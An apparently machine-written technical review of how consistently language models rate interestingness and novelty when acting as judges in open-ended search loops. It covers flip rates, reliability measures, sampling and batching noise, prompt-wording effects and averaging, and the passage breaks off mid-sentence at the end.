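# How consistent language models are when they rate what is interesting

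## How language models are used to judge what is interesting

Open-ended search is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which a program keeps producing new things, such as tasks for a simulated robot, mathematical conjectures, short stories or ideas for experiments. The program has no final goal, unlike an ordinary search program, which stops once it has found the shortest route or the winning move. It generates a candidate, decides whether the candidate is worth adding to a stored collection, called the archive, and draws on the archive to generate the next one. This cycle is called the open-ended loop.

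Many of these programs leave the decision to a language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question. The program shows the model a candidate and asks whether it is interesting, or new enough to keep. A model in this role is called the judge. The language model that writes the candidates is called the generator, and one model may do both jobs. The admission decision is the judge's yes or no on whether a candidate enters the archive.

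Researchers seldom check language models' verdicts on what is interesting against human choices. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, observes that exploring programs usually rely on a hand-picked formula or a language model, and neither is known to match what people value. Measurements from inside a running loop are even rarer. Most of the evidence therefore comes from studies of related questions, such as how consistently models rate the novelty of research ideas or the general quality of a text.

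### Why a search without a goal needs a judge

A task can be new without being interesting. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a learning program that rearranges silverware for ever. Each arrangement differs slightly from the last and the program can learn every one, but hardly any are worth the time. Filtering tasks by difficulty does not help much, because such filters track learning progress, the recent change in the program's success rate on a task. They remove tasks that are far too hard or already mastered, but keep endless dull variations that the program can still learn.

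Researchers have tried many formulas for separating the interesting from the dull, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) review the main families in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. A formula can reward rarity, but in a large space almost every candidate is unseen, so the score depends entirely on which candidates the programmer chose to treat as the same. A formula can also reward surprise, measured by how badly a model predicts the candidate, but a program that seeks surprise will keep watching television static, which is always unpredictable and teaches it nothing. Zhang and colleagues add that a program rewarded for novelty can produce a mass of trivial results that differ only superficially. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

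Formulas have some value, and they work best in mathematics. Gangloff tested several on Mathlib, a large library of machine-checked theorems whose contributors mark the main results of each file. The ratio of proof length to statement length, which some recent systems use as their only criterion, ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one in 68.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A weighted combination of features reached 78.3%. But Mathlib is unusual because every proof and dependency can be counted. Gangloff also tried to predict which results in ordinary mathematical papers their authors chose to state in the introduction. Features of the statement alone picked the right result from a pair only 52.9% of the time. Research ideas and stories have even fewer features that can be counted.

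### One turn of the loop

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) built a complete loop that generates tasks for a simulated robot. The archive starts with a few task descriptions. On each turn, the program picks one entry at random, fetches the entries most similar to it (including tasks the robot tried and failed), and passes them to the generator. The generator writes a new task in plain English, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. Another model call turns the description into code for the simulated world and the reward, with up to five attempts to get the code to run.

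The program then looks up the archived tasks closest to the new one, and the judge decides whether the new task is interesting compared with them. If it isn't, the program discards it and generates another. If it is, the robot trains on it by trial and error, and a separate check determines whether the robot succeeded. The program archives tasks the robot masters as successes and tasks it can't solve after a set number of revisions as failures, so the judge in effect decides which tasks enter the archive.

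Faldor and colleagues compare this to how a scientist reads a handful of papers, has an idea, and only then checks the wider literature for whether the idea is new. The generator is given only a small part of the archive, so it can easily repeat something in the rest of it. They also rely on the observation that a model can often evaluate a solution more easily than produce one.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses a different admission rule in a loop on short stories and opinion pieces. Its archive is a grid in which each cell stands for a kind of text, such as a horror story with a happy ending. A language model assigns each new text to a cell and scores its quality, and the text is admitted if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the text already there. The model isn't asked to rate how interesting the text is. A wrong score can replace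 a better text with a worse one, whereas a wrong yes in the robot loop wastes a training run and leaves a dull task in the archive for later tasks to build on.

### The argument from human text, and an objection

The practice of asking a language model what is interesting goes back to *OMNI* (open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness). The paper argues that language models have absorbed human notions of interest, including the parts nobody has managed to define, because they learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people find interesting or boring. A programmer can therefore ask the model instead of looking for a formula for interestingness.

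Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 boring ones, which were numerical repeats such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the learning program could not complete. GPT-3, a language model, received a list of what the program already did well and sorted the tasks into interesting and boring. Boring tasks then became a thousand times less likely to be selected. Programs that practised tasks at random learned 4 tasks, 3 of them interesting, while those guided by learning progress learned 55, 9 of them interesting. Adding GPT-3's judgments raised these totals to 82 and 14. In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, where GPT-4 proposed the tasks, programs guided by the model's judgments learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 for learning progress and none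 for random choice.

A judge of this kind helps in these settings, but the experiment is weaker evidence about taste. The researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were boring, and in the main Crafter test these were repeats of other tasks with a different number. The prompt included examples in which collecting two or three pieces of wood counts as uninteresting for a player who can already collect wood. GPT-3 performed almost as well as an oracle, a stand-in for a faultless judge, and it also handled boring tasks that were synonyms or combinations of the interesting ones. But spotting a disguised repeat is much easier than telling whether an unfamiliar research idea deserves a month of work. Zhang and colleagues expected any model of what is interesting to develop faults once a program optimises against it, and they proposed correcting it with new human ratings.

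Herrmann and Schmidhuber object to the premise. They accept that the method has worked in practice but question how far it will generalise. A machine learns differently from a person and starts from different knowledge, so what helps a person learn next may not help the machine. A truly open-ended search should also reach areas beyond human intuition, where it is unclear whether a model trained on human writing can tell a promising direction from a dead end. A language model also has no special insight into what it could still learn itself.

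Their alternative is to call something interesting if it is expected to lead to future compression progress. A system makes compression progress when learning something new lets it describe all its data in fewer bits. Measuring this progress requires doing the learning first, but a search has to choose beforehand where to spend its effort. They therefore ask whether past progress predicts future progress, and prove that, in an idealised setting, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. They confirmed the trend on three very simple computing systems, one of them a cellular automaton (a row of cells that update by a fixed rule). None of these experiments involved anything like a list of research ideas, so the theory offers a different account of what is interesting but cannot yet replace a language model as the judge.

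The objection has little force if the archive is meant for human readers, because human interest is then the right target. It is serious when the loop is meant to train an ever more capable machine, since a judge could agree perfectly with human experts and still steer the machine badly.

### Three forms of the question

The simplest method is to have the model answer yes or no. In *OMNI*, the model is told that a player can already collect wood, and it labels each further task True if it is interesting and False if it is not. It labels making a wooden pickaxe True and collecting two pieces of wood False.

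Other systems ask the model for a score. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a program that automates machine-learning research from the idea to the written paper. Its prompt shows the model its earlier ideas and asks it to propose the next one and, in the same reply, rate that idea from 1 to 10 for "Interestingness", feasibility and novelty. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) documents the same three self-assigned ratings in the template-based version of the system.

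A program can also have the model choose between two candidates. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) contains a prompt in which the model reads the background of a research paper and then compares two hypotheses for novelty. The prompt defines novelty partly by whether the hypotheses introduce "new, unseen, and interesting ideas", so interest counts only as part of novelty. Separate versions of the prompt compare feasibility and how believable the hypotheses sound.

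Pointwise rating scores one candidate alone, and pairwise rating chooses the better of two. Converting one form of judgment into another requires an extra choice or loses information. Using scores to decide what enters an archive requires a cutoff, and moving it from 6 to 7 changes the archive even if the judge stays the same. A pairwise choice always produces a winner, even when both candidates are dull. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish clear cases from borderline ones, although Bradley and colleagues recover some of this difference by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" and using the logarithm as a quality score.

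### How a judge can be reliable and wrong

Ratings can contain two kinds of error. Random error varies when the program repeats a question. Systematic error is a bias that recurs every time, such as higher ratings for longer text. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong.

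Consistency in this sense is reliability. For a judge it is the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between candidates:

reliability = variance between candidates ÷ (variance between candidates + variance from random error)

Validity is how well the ratings match what they are meant to measure, which here is the interest of people competent in the field. The invented ratings below show how validity can differ from consistency. Competent readers and two judges score five research ideas from 1 to 10, and each judge rates every idea twice.

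| Idea | Length in words | Competent readers | Judge A, run 1 | Judge A, run 2 | Judge B, run 1 | Judge B, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Q | 240 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| R | 120 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| S | 300 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| T | 180 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Judge A gives each idea the same score on every run, but its scores follow the length of the text. With a cutoff of 6, it admits Q, S and T on both runs and rejects P, the best of the five ideas. Judge B's scores vary, so it admits P and R on one run and P and Q on the other. But the average of its two runs puts all five ideas in the readers' order, while averaging more runs of judge A would leave its scores the same.

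The formula does not penalise judge A for the length bonus, because length is a real difference between the ideas. The variance that the bonus creates counts as variance between candidates, which raises reliability. This is why the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter warns that reliability analysis cannot detect bias, and that two judges with the same bias will agree with each other.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports a real case close to judge A. In one trial, the system labelled all ten of its own ideas as novel, along with the two ideas it had started from. Several were already well documented, including micro-batching, a technique for training models. The evaluators suspected that the system was matching keywords in a literature database without analysing the content of the papers. The labels concerned novelty rather than interest, but the lesson applies directly to an admission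 decision. If every rerun had returned the same twelve labels, the judge would have looked perfectly consistent without distinguishing any idea from the others.

### Measures of agreement

Four measures recur in the literature on model judges.

- The flip rate is the share of repeated verdicts on one item that differ from the most common verdict. Ten runs with eight yeses and two noes give a flip rate of 20%.
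- The intraclass correlation applies to numerical scores and estimates reliability as defined above. In the table it is 1 for judge A and about 0.71 for judge B.
- Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level, and it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings.
- Rank correlation measures whether two sets of ratings put the candidates in the same order, from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. Against the competent readers, judge A scores −0.5, and the two runs of judge B score 0.8 and 0.9.

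Correcting for chance matters a great deal when a judge says yes to nearly everything. Two judges that each admit 90% of candidates at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but Krippendorff's alpha would be close to 0 because that agreement is due to chance.

A flip rate also understates how often two runs contradict each other. If a judge gives its usual verdict on a candidate 86% of the time and the opposite verdict 14% of the time, two new runs will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), because either run can be the one that gives the opposite verdict. A 14% flip rate is realistic for some judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which studied model judges in general evaluation rather than on interestingness, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 repeated verdicts 86.6% of the time.

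Two runs disagree on 24% of candidates if every candidate has the same 14% flip rate. If 14% is only an average, they can disagree less. For example, suppose the judge always gives the same verdict on 72% of candidates and gives each of two verdicts half the time on the other 28%. The average flip rate is still 14%, but two runs disagree on only 14% of candidates. Any other mixture with that average gives a disagreement rate between 14% and 24%.

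Published flip rates are hard to compare because not all papers define them the same way. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which tested verdicts on the general quality of chatbot answers, describes its flip rate partly in terms of pairs of reruns that contradict each other. The same judge could have a flip rate of 14% under one definition and 24% under another.

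## Different verdicts from the same question asked twice

A language model can judge the same candidate interesting on one run and dull on the next, even when the question is worded identically. The studies that have measured this random error repeated other questions, such as whether a summary is accurate, which of two chatbot answers is better, or which solution to an arithmetic problem is correct. Their numbers don't transfer directly to interestingness, but the causes of the error still apply because they lie in how language models run rather than in what is being judged.

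### Where the disagreement comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the software draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a model acting as a judge that gives "yes" a probability of 0.86 and "no" 0.14 will answer no about once in seven runs. At temperature 0.5 it would answer no about once in 39 runs. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, and a different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

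On commercial services, answers are often not repeatable even at temperature zero, the setting that should make them so. Zhu and Zhang (2026) describe the known mechanism in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. A server groups requests that arrive at the same time into a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round after every addition, so a different order gives a slightly different total, and the probabilities shift in their last digits. This has no effect when one token is much more probable than the others, but when two are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different word.

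Zhu and Zhang measured the effect of server load by running a freely downloadable model on their own machine, with software designed to give the same result for any batch size. The model ranked ten solutions to an arithmetic problem, and they repeated the same 100 requests several times. Excluding malformed replies, 1.28% of repeated rankings differed on a quiet server, and 10.75% differed when eight other streams of requests were running. Heavy traffic alone can therefore make a judge less consistent. But they tested only one model on one type of machine, and they don't claim that batching explains all the disagreement they found on commercial services.

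A provider can also change what runs behind a model's name. Some names are aliases that the provider can redirect to a newer version. Even a dated name fixes only the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the provider can still replace the hardware and software that run the model. Users are unlikely to notice these changes. Some services return a code, called a fingerprint, that identifies the current configuration, but Zhu and Zhang found it of little use. Of the four providers they tested, two returned no code, OpenAI returned 19 different codes in a day, and DeepSeek returned the same code throughout even though its rankings varied.

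Over a few days, such changes seem to add little to the disagreement already found between runs on the same day. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 ranking requests to one provider five times a day on two days. Two runs on the same day typically gave identical rankings for 80.5% of requests, and two runs on different days for 80.0%. A repeat over five further days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. An open-ended loop that runs for months is more exposed to such changes, because the provider may retire the model while the archive is still full of candidates that the model admitted.

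### How often verdicts change

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three openly available models judge the same texts three times with identical prompts and settings. The simplest task was to say whether a summary was consistent with its source article. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.33 across the three runs for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. Researchers usually ask for at least 0.8. On a second set of summaries, the models rated separate qualities from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were fairly consistent about how well the sentences fitted together and whether the facts were right, but all three models were very inconsistent about fluency.

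The judges did worse on MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which two chatbots answer the same question and a follow-up. The judge picks the better chatbot or declares a tie. Alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for just 61.3% of the conversations. In the rest, either two or all three of the possible pairs of runs disagreed, so two runs disagreed on average on between 26% and 39% of all conversations. Picking the better conversation is closer to judging interest than checking a summary is, because no source text settles the answer.

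*The Coin Flip Judge?* used fewer tasks and many more repeats. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared the same two answers 50 times on 29 tasks, which ranged from coding to ethics. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but it varied widely between tasks. Half of the tasks had flip rates of no more than about 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, and each judge gave the same verdict every time on at least eight tasks. Eight other tasks had flip rates above 20%. The highest was 56%, which is possible only because the judges could declare a tie. Coding, writing and reasoning tended to be less stable than factual knowledge, but each category had only two to four tasks and the differences were not statistically significant.

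Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one task, GPT-4.1-mini still split its verdicts evenly.

These flip rates come from two small models made by the same provider, and the study deliberately used answers of similar quality. Judges would probably flip less often if one answer were clearly better. The study also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so a judge that always preferred the first answer would choose each one about half the time. Its flip rate would be near 50% even if its judgments involved no randomness. The 13.6% may therefore reflect both order effects and sampling noise.

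The study reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 tasks and attributes this to a preference for the first position. But answer A was both shown first and written by GPT-4o-mini, so the judge may instead have preferred its own text. GPT-4.1-mini favoured A on 17 tasks, which could easily be chance. The study also tried a reworded prompt with the same meaning on ten tasks, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 comparisons. Some of those changes may also be chance, since 20 trials can't establish a firm majority when the judge is evenly split on a task.

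When the judges rated each answer alone from 1 to 10, the average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, while a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. Yet when they saw both answers together, they usually picked a winner, even though they could declare a tie. *The Coin Flip Judge?* concludes that comparing answers in pairs creates differences that aren't there. This is plausible for tasks where the verdict often flipped. For tasks where it never changed, a better explanation may be that the judges detected a small but real difference, which whole-number scores hide when both answers get a 9.

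Zhu and Zhang also found that scores were steady but rankings were not. They preregistered their study, fixing the pass marks before collecting the data. In one experiment, a model read part of a worked arithmetic solution and gave a probability that the solution was correct, which served as its score. When they asked again, the score typically moved by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the rank correlation between the original and repeated orderings of each task's four solutions was typically only 0.400, against a pass mark of 0.90. In about 84% of tasks the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. The smallest gap between two scores in a task was typically about three ten-billionths, so even a tiny error could reverse their order.

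In their other experiment, the model ranked ten solutions at once, and Zhu and Zhang resent 100 requests unchanged at least 24 hours later. The complete ranking stayed the same in 78 cases, fewer than the 99 they had required. The top solution was the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order. An open-ended loop that keeps only the best of ten candidates would therefore be much less exposed to this error than one that relies on the whole ranking.

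### What makes a judgment stable

Some language models give almost identical scores when they rate the same material again. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score sentences completed by other models, from 0 for a badly misaligned completion, such as a threat of violence, to 10 for a fully aligned one. In three runs at temperature zero, the model gave 94 of 100 completions the same score every time, and the intraclass correlation was 0.977. del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark 20 plans for an asteroid-mining mission five times each, using 26 true-or-false criteria. The intraclass correlation for a single marking was 0.748.

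Part of this difference may come from the items, because Schreiber and Goldstein picked roughly equal numbers of low, middling and high-scoring completions, whereas all 20 mission plans came from GPT-5 and were probably more alike. Reliability rises when the candidates differ more, even if the judge's random error stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the variance was about 0.44 between tasks and 0.36 between repeated scores, which gives a reliability of 0.55. If the same judges scored candidates whose real scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the same random error would give a reliability of 0.96 (9 ÷ 9.36). A developer who tests a judge on a mixture of very good and very bad ideas can therefore measure high reliability even if the judge is unreliable on ideas of similar quality.

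Candidates in an open-ended loop are often similar. For example, the generator in Faldor and colleagues' robot loop works from a cluster of related archived tasks. How consistently a candidate passes or fails depends on how far its average score is from the cutoff, relative to the size of the random error. Suppose the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the figure in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. With a cutoff of 7, a candidate whose long-run average score is 8.5 would pass on more than 99% of runs, but one with an average of 7.1 would pass on only about 57%.

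A more precise question may also help. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that improves software, charts and texts over several rounds, with GPT-4o as the judge. Before the loop starts, a language model splits the user's instruction into separate requirements. The judge then answers questions such as "Does the title exist?" instead of "Is this chart good?", and a candidate's score is the share of requirements it meets. This score measures how well the candidate follows instructions, which is much easier to split into separate checks than how interesting it is. A judge could check whether a new task repeats an archived one, but a list of such checks may miss whatever makes an unusual idea worth pursuing. Checklists don't remove random error either, as the 26 criteria for the mission plans show.

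When candidates meet nearly every requirement on such a checklist, their scores may barely vary between runs because no score can exceed 100%. Suppose a judge checks ten requirements and its answers vary independently. If each answer has a 50% chance of being yes, the score has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. That falls to about 7 points if the chance is 95%, and to about 3 if it is 99%. A lenient judge that answers yes to almost everything would produce the same small spread. A better test is whether the judge ranks the high-scoring candidates in the same order each time, because the loop has to choose between them.

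In an open-ended loop, the criterion tends to be vague and the candidates similar, so the judge is more likely to behave like the judges on MT-Bench than like Claude Haiku 4.5 in the alignment test.

### Averaging, voting and reading probabilities

The obvious remedy is to ask several times and average the scores, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

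kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k independent ratings, and it follows from the definition of reliability. Averaging leaves the variance between candidates unchanged and divides the variance from random error by k. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, real differences account for 0.4 of the variance and random error for 0.6. With three ratings the random part falls to 0.2, and reliability rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. With five ratings the random part is 0.12 and reliability is 0.77. Reaching 0.9 would take 14 ratings.

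For the mission plans, del Campo and colleagues report a reliability of 0.937 for the average of five markings, which is what the formula gives for r = 0.748. This match is not an independent test of the formula, because the standard way to calculate the reliability of an average makes the same assumptions.

The most important assumption behind averaging repeated answers is that their errors are independent. Near temperature zero, the answers are mostly copies of each other, so a mistake in one usually appears in all of them and averaging removes little error. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared single runs and majority votes on the summary-checking task, measuring accuracy against human labels and giving equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries. Llama 3.1's accuracy was 59.1% on a single run with sampling, 58.4% with sampling switched off, and 61.4% with the majority verdict of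 three sampled runs. For Qwen 3 the figures were 79.4%, 79.2% and 80.6%. Switching off sampling made the judges more repeatable but no more accurate, whereas voting improved accuracy slightly.

For yes-or-no admission decisions, a majority vote replaces the average. *The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates that the majority of 3 trials matches the 50-trial verdict about 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 matches it 95% of the time. The study needed 11 trials to reach 95% because the flips were concentrated in a minority of tasks. If every task had a flip rate of 14%, 3 trials would be enough for about 95%. The 15 least stable tasks needed 15 trials to reach 90%, and did not reach 95% even with 50.

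A majority vote is unreliable when a judge's verdicts on a candidate split almost evenly. If the judge says yes 55% of the time, the majority of 11 calls will be no in about 37% of cases. Making 11 calls for every candidate is also wasteful when many verdicts never change. *The Coin Flip Judge?* therefore suggests starting with 5 to 10 trials per candidate and adding more only for close cases.

The program must also follow a stopping rule that prevents it from asking until it gets a particular answer. Zhu and Zhang recommend fixing the number of calls in advance and counting all of them. If a program repeated the question until it got a yes, a dull candidate with a 14% chance of approval on each call would be approved within five calls 53% of the time. A generator that keeps submitting slight variations of a rejected idea could have much the same effect.

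Zhu and Zhang's simulations show that averaging works better in some cases than in others. For the rankings of ten solutions, combining five runs into one ranking would raise the rate of exact agreement from about 80% to 98%, assuming that random errors mainly swap neighbours. For the groups of four nearly equal solutions, they simulated replacing the probability score with the average of up to 500 yes-or-no answers per measurement. The typical rank correlation reached only 0.57, though the design would have needed 748,000 model calls. Likewise, if r is zero because the candidates don't really differ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives zero however many ratings the program collects.

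A program can also reduce sampling error by reading the probabilities of the possible scores instead of the single score the model writes. If a judge gives the digit 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the weighted average is 7.1. The same judge would vary between 6, 7 and 8 across runs if it wrote a single digit at temperature 1. The quality score of Bradley and colleagues similarly compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". G-Eval, an earlier method that Haldar and Hockenmaier discuss, drew 20 scores from GPT-4 and weighted them by their probabilities.

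Reading the probabilities removes randomness only from the final step. If the judge reasons in writing first, the reasoning can still differ between runs. Reading the probabilities also doesn't help with near-ties. In Zhu and Zhang's experiment with four solutions, the scores came from probabilities, and their order was still unstable. Some services don't reveal the probabilities.

### Errors that survive repetition

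Repeating a question doesn't reduce systematic error. In an early version of their experiment, Zhu and Zhang asked a model to answer A if a solution was correct and B if it wasn't, then swapped the meanings of the letters. The probabilities typically changed by only 0.023, but the rank correlation between the two versions was −0.632, so the swap tended to reverse the ranking. Repeating the original question would have reproduced the model's bias toward one letter. Zhu and Zhang instead asked both versions and averaged the results, which cancels most of this bias.

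Differences between judge models are another example. For *MÖVE*, a set of tests for language models in German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o Mini rate 200 answers or summaries per task ten times on qualities such as factual accuracy. The scores varied even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, which is supposed to make random draws repeatable. But they differed two to four times as much from the scores of two other judges as they did between GPT-4o Mini's own runs. More calls to GPT-4o Mini would have given a more exact estimate of its average scores without bringing them closer to the other judges' scores. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which was almost perfectly consistent in the alignment test, reached an alpha of only 0.627 with GPT-4.1-mini on the same completions.

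Taking the majority of repeated verdicts can make a systematic error worse. Suppose a bias toward longer text leads a judge to choose the duller of two ideas 60% of the time. The majority of 11 independent verdicts would then choose the duller idea about 75% of the time.

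## Effects of wording, scale and question format

Asking a model the same question many times gives a precise answer to that question, but different wording could produce a different answer. An open-ended loop usually keeps the same prompt for a whole run, so any bias in the prompt affects every admission decision.

### How a question can change the verdict

The words "interesting", "novel", "surprising" and "worthwhile" apply to different ideas, though developers often use them interchangeably. Novelty depends on what already exists, surprise on what the reader expected, and worth on benefits and drawbacks. Even paraphrasing a prompt can change its meaning. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) contains three prompts for judging whether a reply in a conversation is interesting. The first asks only that, the second asks whether the reply is "engaging and interesting", and the third whether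 it is "captivating and interesting". A dry but informative reply could fit the first description but not the third.

An invented research idea, for example, might be to predict when a bridge needs repair from the sound of its traffic, recorded on nearby residents' phones. The judge might rate this idea as useful and slightly unusual, but engineers already monitor bridges by sound. Whether the idea is admitted could then depend only on the question the judge is asked.

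| What changes | Question that admits the idea | Question that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Is it worthwhile? | Is it novel? |
| Definition | New combinations of known methods count as novel | Simple combinations of known methods do not count |
| Scale | Score from 1 to 10: the judge gives 6, and the cutoff is 6 | Five labelled steps: the judge picks "somewhat novel", and the cutoff is "novel" |
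| Reasons | Answer yes or no at once | List the closest existing work, then answer |
| Format | Is it more interesting than this routine idea? | Is it interesting enough to keep? |

The labelled steps resemble a real prompt in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), whose scale runs from "not novel" to "highly innovative and novel". The labels define what each score on such a scale means, so a cutoff of 3 or 4 means little without them.

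In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), judges ranked language models by the marketing ideas they had written, and changing the judge or the emphasis of the prompt substantially reordered the models. One prompt rewarded surprise above all and tolerated rough phrasing. With that prompt, three judges' rankings had a rank correlation of only 0.25 to 0.36 with human rankings, and 0.27 to 0.60 for a task that called for wild ideas. These rankings compare whole systems, so they don't show how often the verdict on a single idea would change.

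### A test on the novelty of research ideas

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested several such changes on judges of research novelty. They took ideas from papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The 154 ideas they counted as novel came from accepted papers with ratings in the top tenth of their research area, where most reviewers praised the originality and none disputed it. The 145 they counted as not novel came from rejected papers in the bottom tenth, where most reviewers disputed the originality and none praised it. The judges saw only the abstracts, without the results.

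Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, wrote another 154 abstracts, given only the name of a research area and a request for a novel idea. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that these were less novel than the top papers. As a check, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea the model had written, and chose the human idea every time. The strongest judge had not chosen the human idea in 25 of these pairs.

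The six judges were three versions of Anthropic's Claude and three of OpenAI's GPT-5. For pointwise verdicts, the researchers took the majority of three calls. For pairwise verdicts, they made six calls, three with the ideas in each order, and the idea with more votes won. A 3–3 split was a tie, which they counted as a failure in the main results.

The standard prompt defined novelty, warned against crediting haphazard combinations of known methods, and asked for reasons before the verdict. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 chose the human idea over the generated one in 77.9% of pairs. Accuracy rose to 93.5% with a much shorter prompt that had no definition and asked for no reasons, but stated that conference reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not. Without the statement about reviewers, the short prompt asked only which idea was novel, and accuracy fell to 40.9%, worse than guessing.

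The two short prompts covered the same pairs, so a gap of 52.6 points means at least 52.6% of the verdicts changed, and the actual figure was 55.8%. These changes show inconsistency even if some of the labels are wrong, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

Mentioning reviewers did not help by itself. GPT-5.4 was only about 60% accurate when told that reviewers had found one idea *more* novel than the other. The useful information may have been that one idea had been judged not novel at all. A developer can't truthfully add this to a prompt in an open-ended loop, because no reviewer has seen the candidates and both or neither may be novel.

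A judge could also do well on these pairs by recognising which abstract a model had written. To reduce this risk, Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism. With these plans, the gap between the two short prompts grew to 68 points for GPT-5.4, so writing style alone doesn't explain it. Generated ideas may still differ in content, for example by being vaguer.

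Removing the statement about reviewers affected Claude Opus 4.6 differently. On pairs of human-written ideas, its accuracy fell by 21 points, entirely because ties rose from 11.0% to 35.7%. Its wrong choices fell from about 10% to 7%. For GPT-5.4, on pairs with a generated idea, wrong choices rose from about 4% to 49%. A loop can send a tied pair for another check, but a wrong choice gives no sign that the pair needs one. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 7 points on the human-written pairs, so a developer who tested both judges only on those pairs would have picked it as the steadier one.

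Deleting the definition's warnings about what should not count as novelty also lowered every judge's pairwise accuracy on pairs with a generated idea, by 5 to 13 points counting ties as half right. It had little effect on most judges when both ideas were human-written. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that generated ideas are more often simple combinations of known methods. If so, the warnings are especially useful in a loop where a model writes every candidate. But the effect depends on the format and the judge. When judges rated human-written ideas one at a time, the same deletion lowered Claude Opus 4.6's macro-F1 score by 6.7 points and raised GPT-5.4's by 10.0. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to performance on novel and not-novel ideas.

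More reasoning did not reliably improve scores. Reducing how much a model reasons before answering lowered its score by at most about 7 points, and it raised GPT-5.4's score on single ideas by 6 points. Two specialised novelty judges, including one from the AI Scientist project, scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary prompt and cost up to 32 times as much.

Sternlicht and colleagues also gave the judges five abstracts of related papers and asked them to assess novelty relative to those papers. This raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some judges. In one case, without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 correctly rejected a generated idea for modelling taste and smell because it was a broad combination of known parts. With the abstracts, it accepted the idea because none of them covered the whole combination. An open-ended loop narrows the question in the same way when it checks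 whether a candidate is new by comparing it with a few archive entries.

The experiment closest to an open-ended loop used only generated ideas. Judges compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model in the same family. Changing the prompt altered between 13.0% and 56.5% of a judge's verdicts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the stronger Claude model won 38.3% of pairs under the standard prompt and 66.9% when the judge was told that reviewers had judged only one of the two ideas novel. Some of these verdicts would probably also have changed if the same prompt had been run twice.

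### Dividing the error among its sources

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends this comparison to several sources of error at once. He had several models judge the same items under every combination of prompt and temperature, with repeats, and fitted the equation

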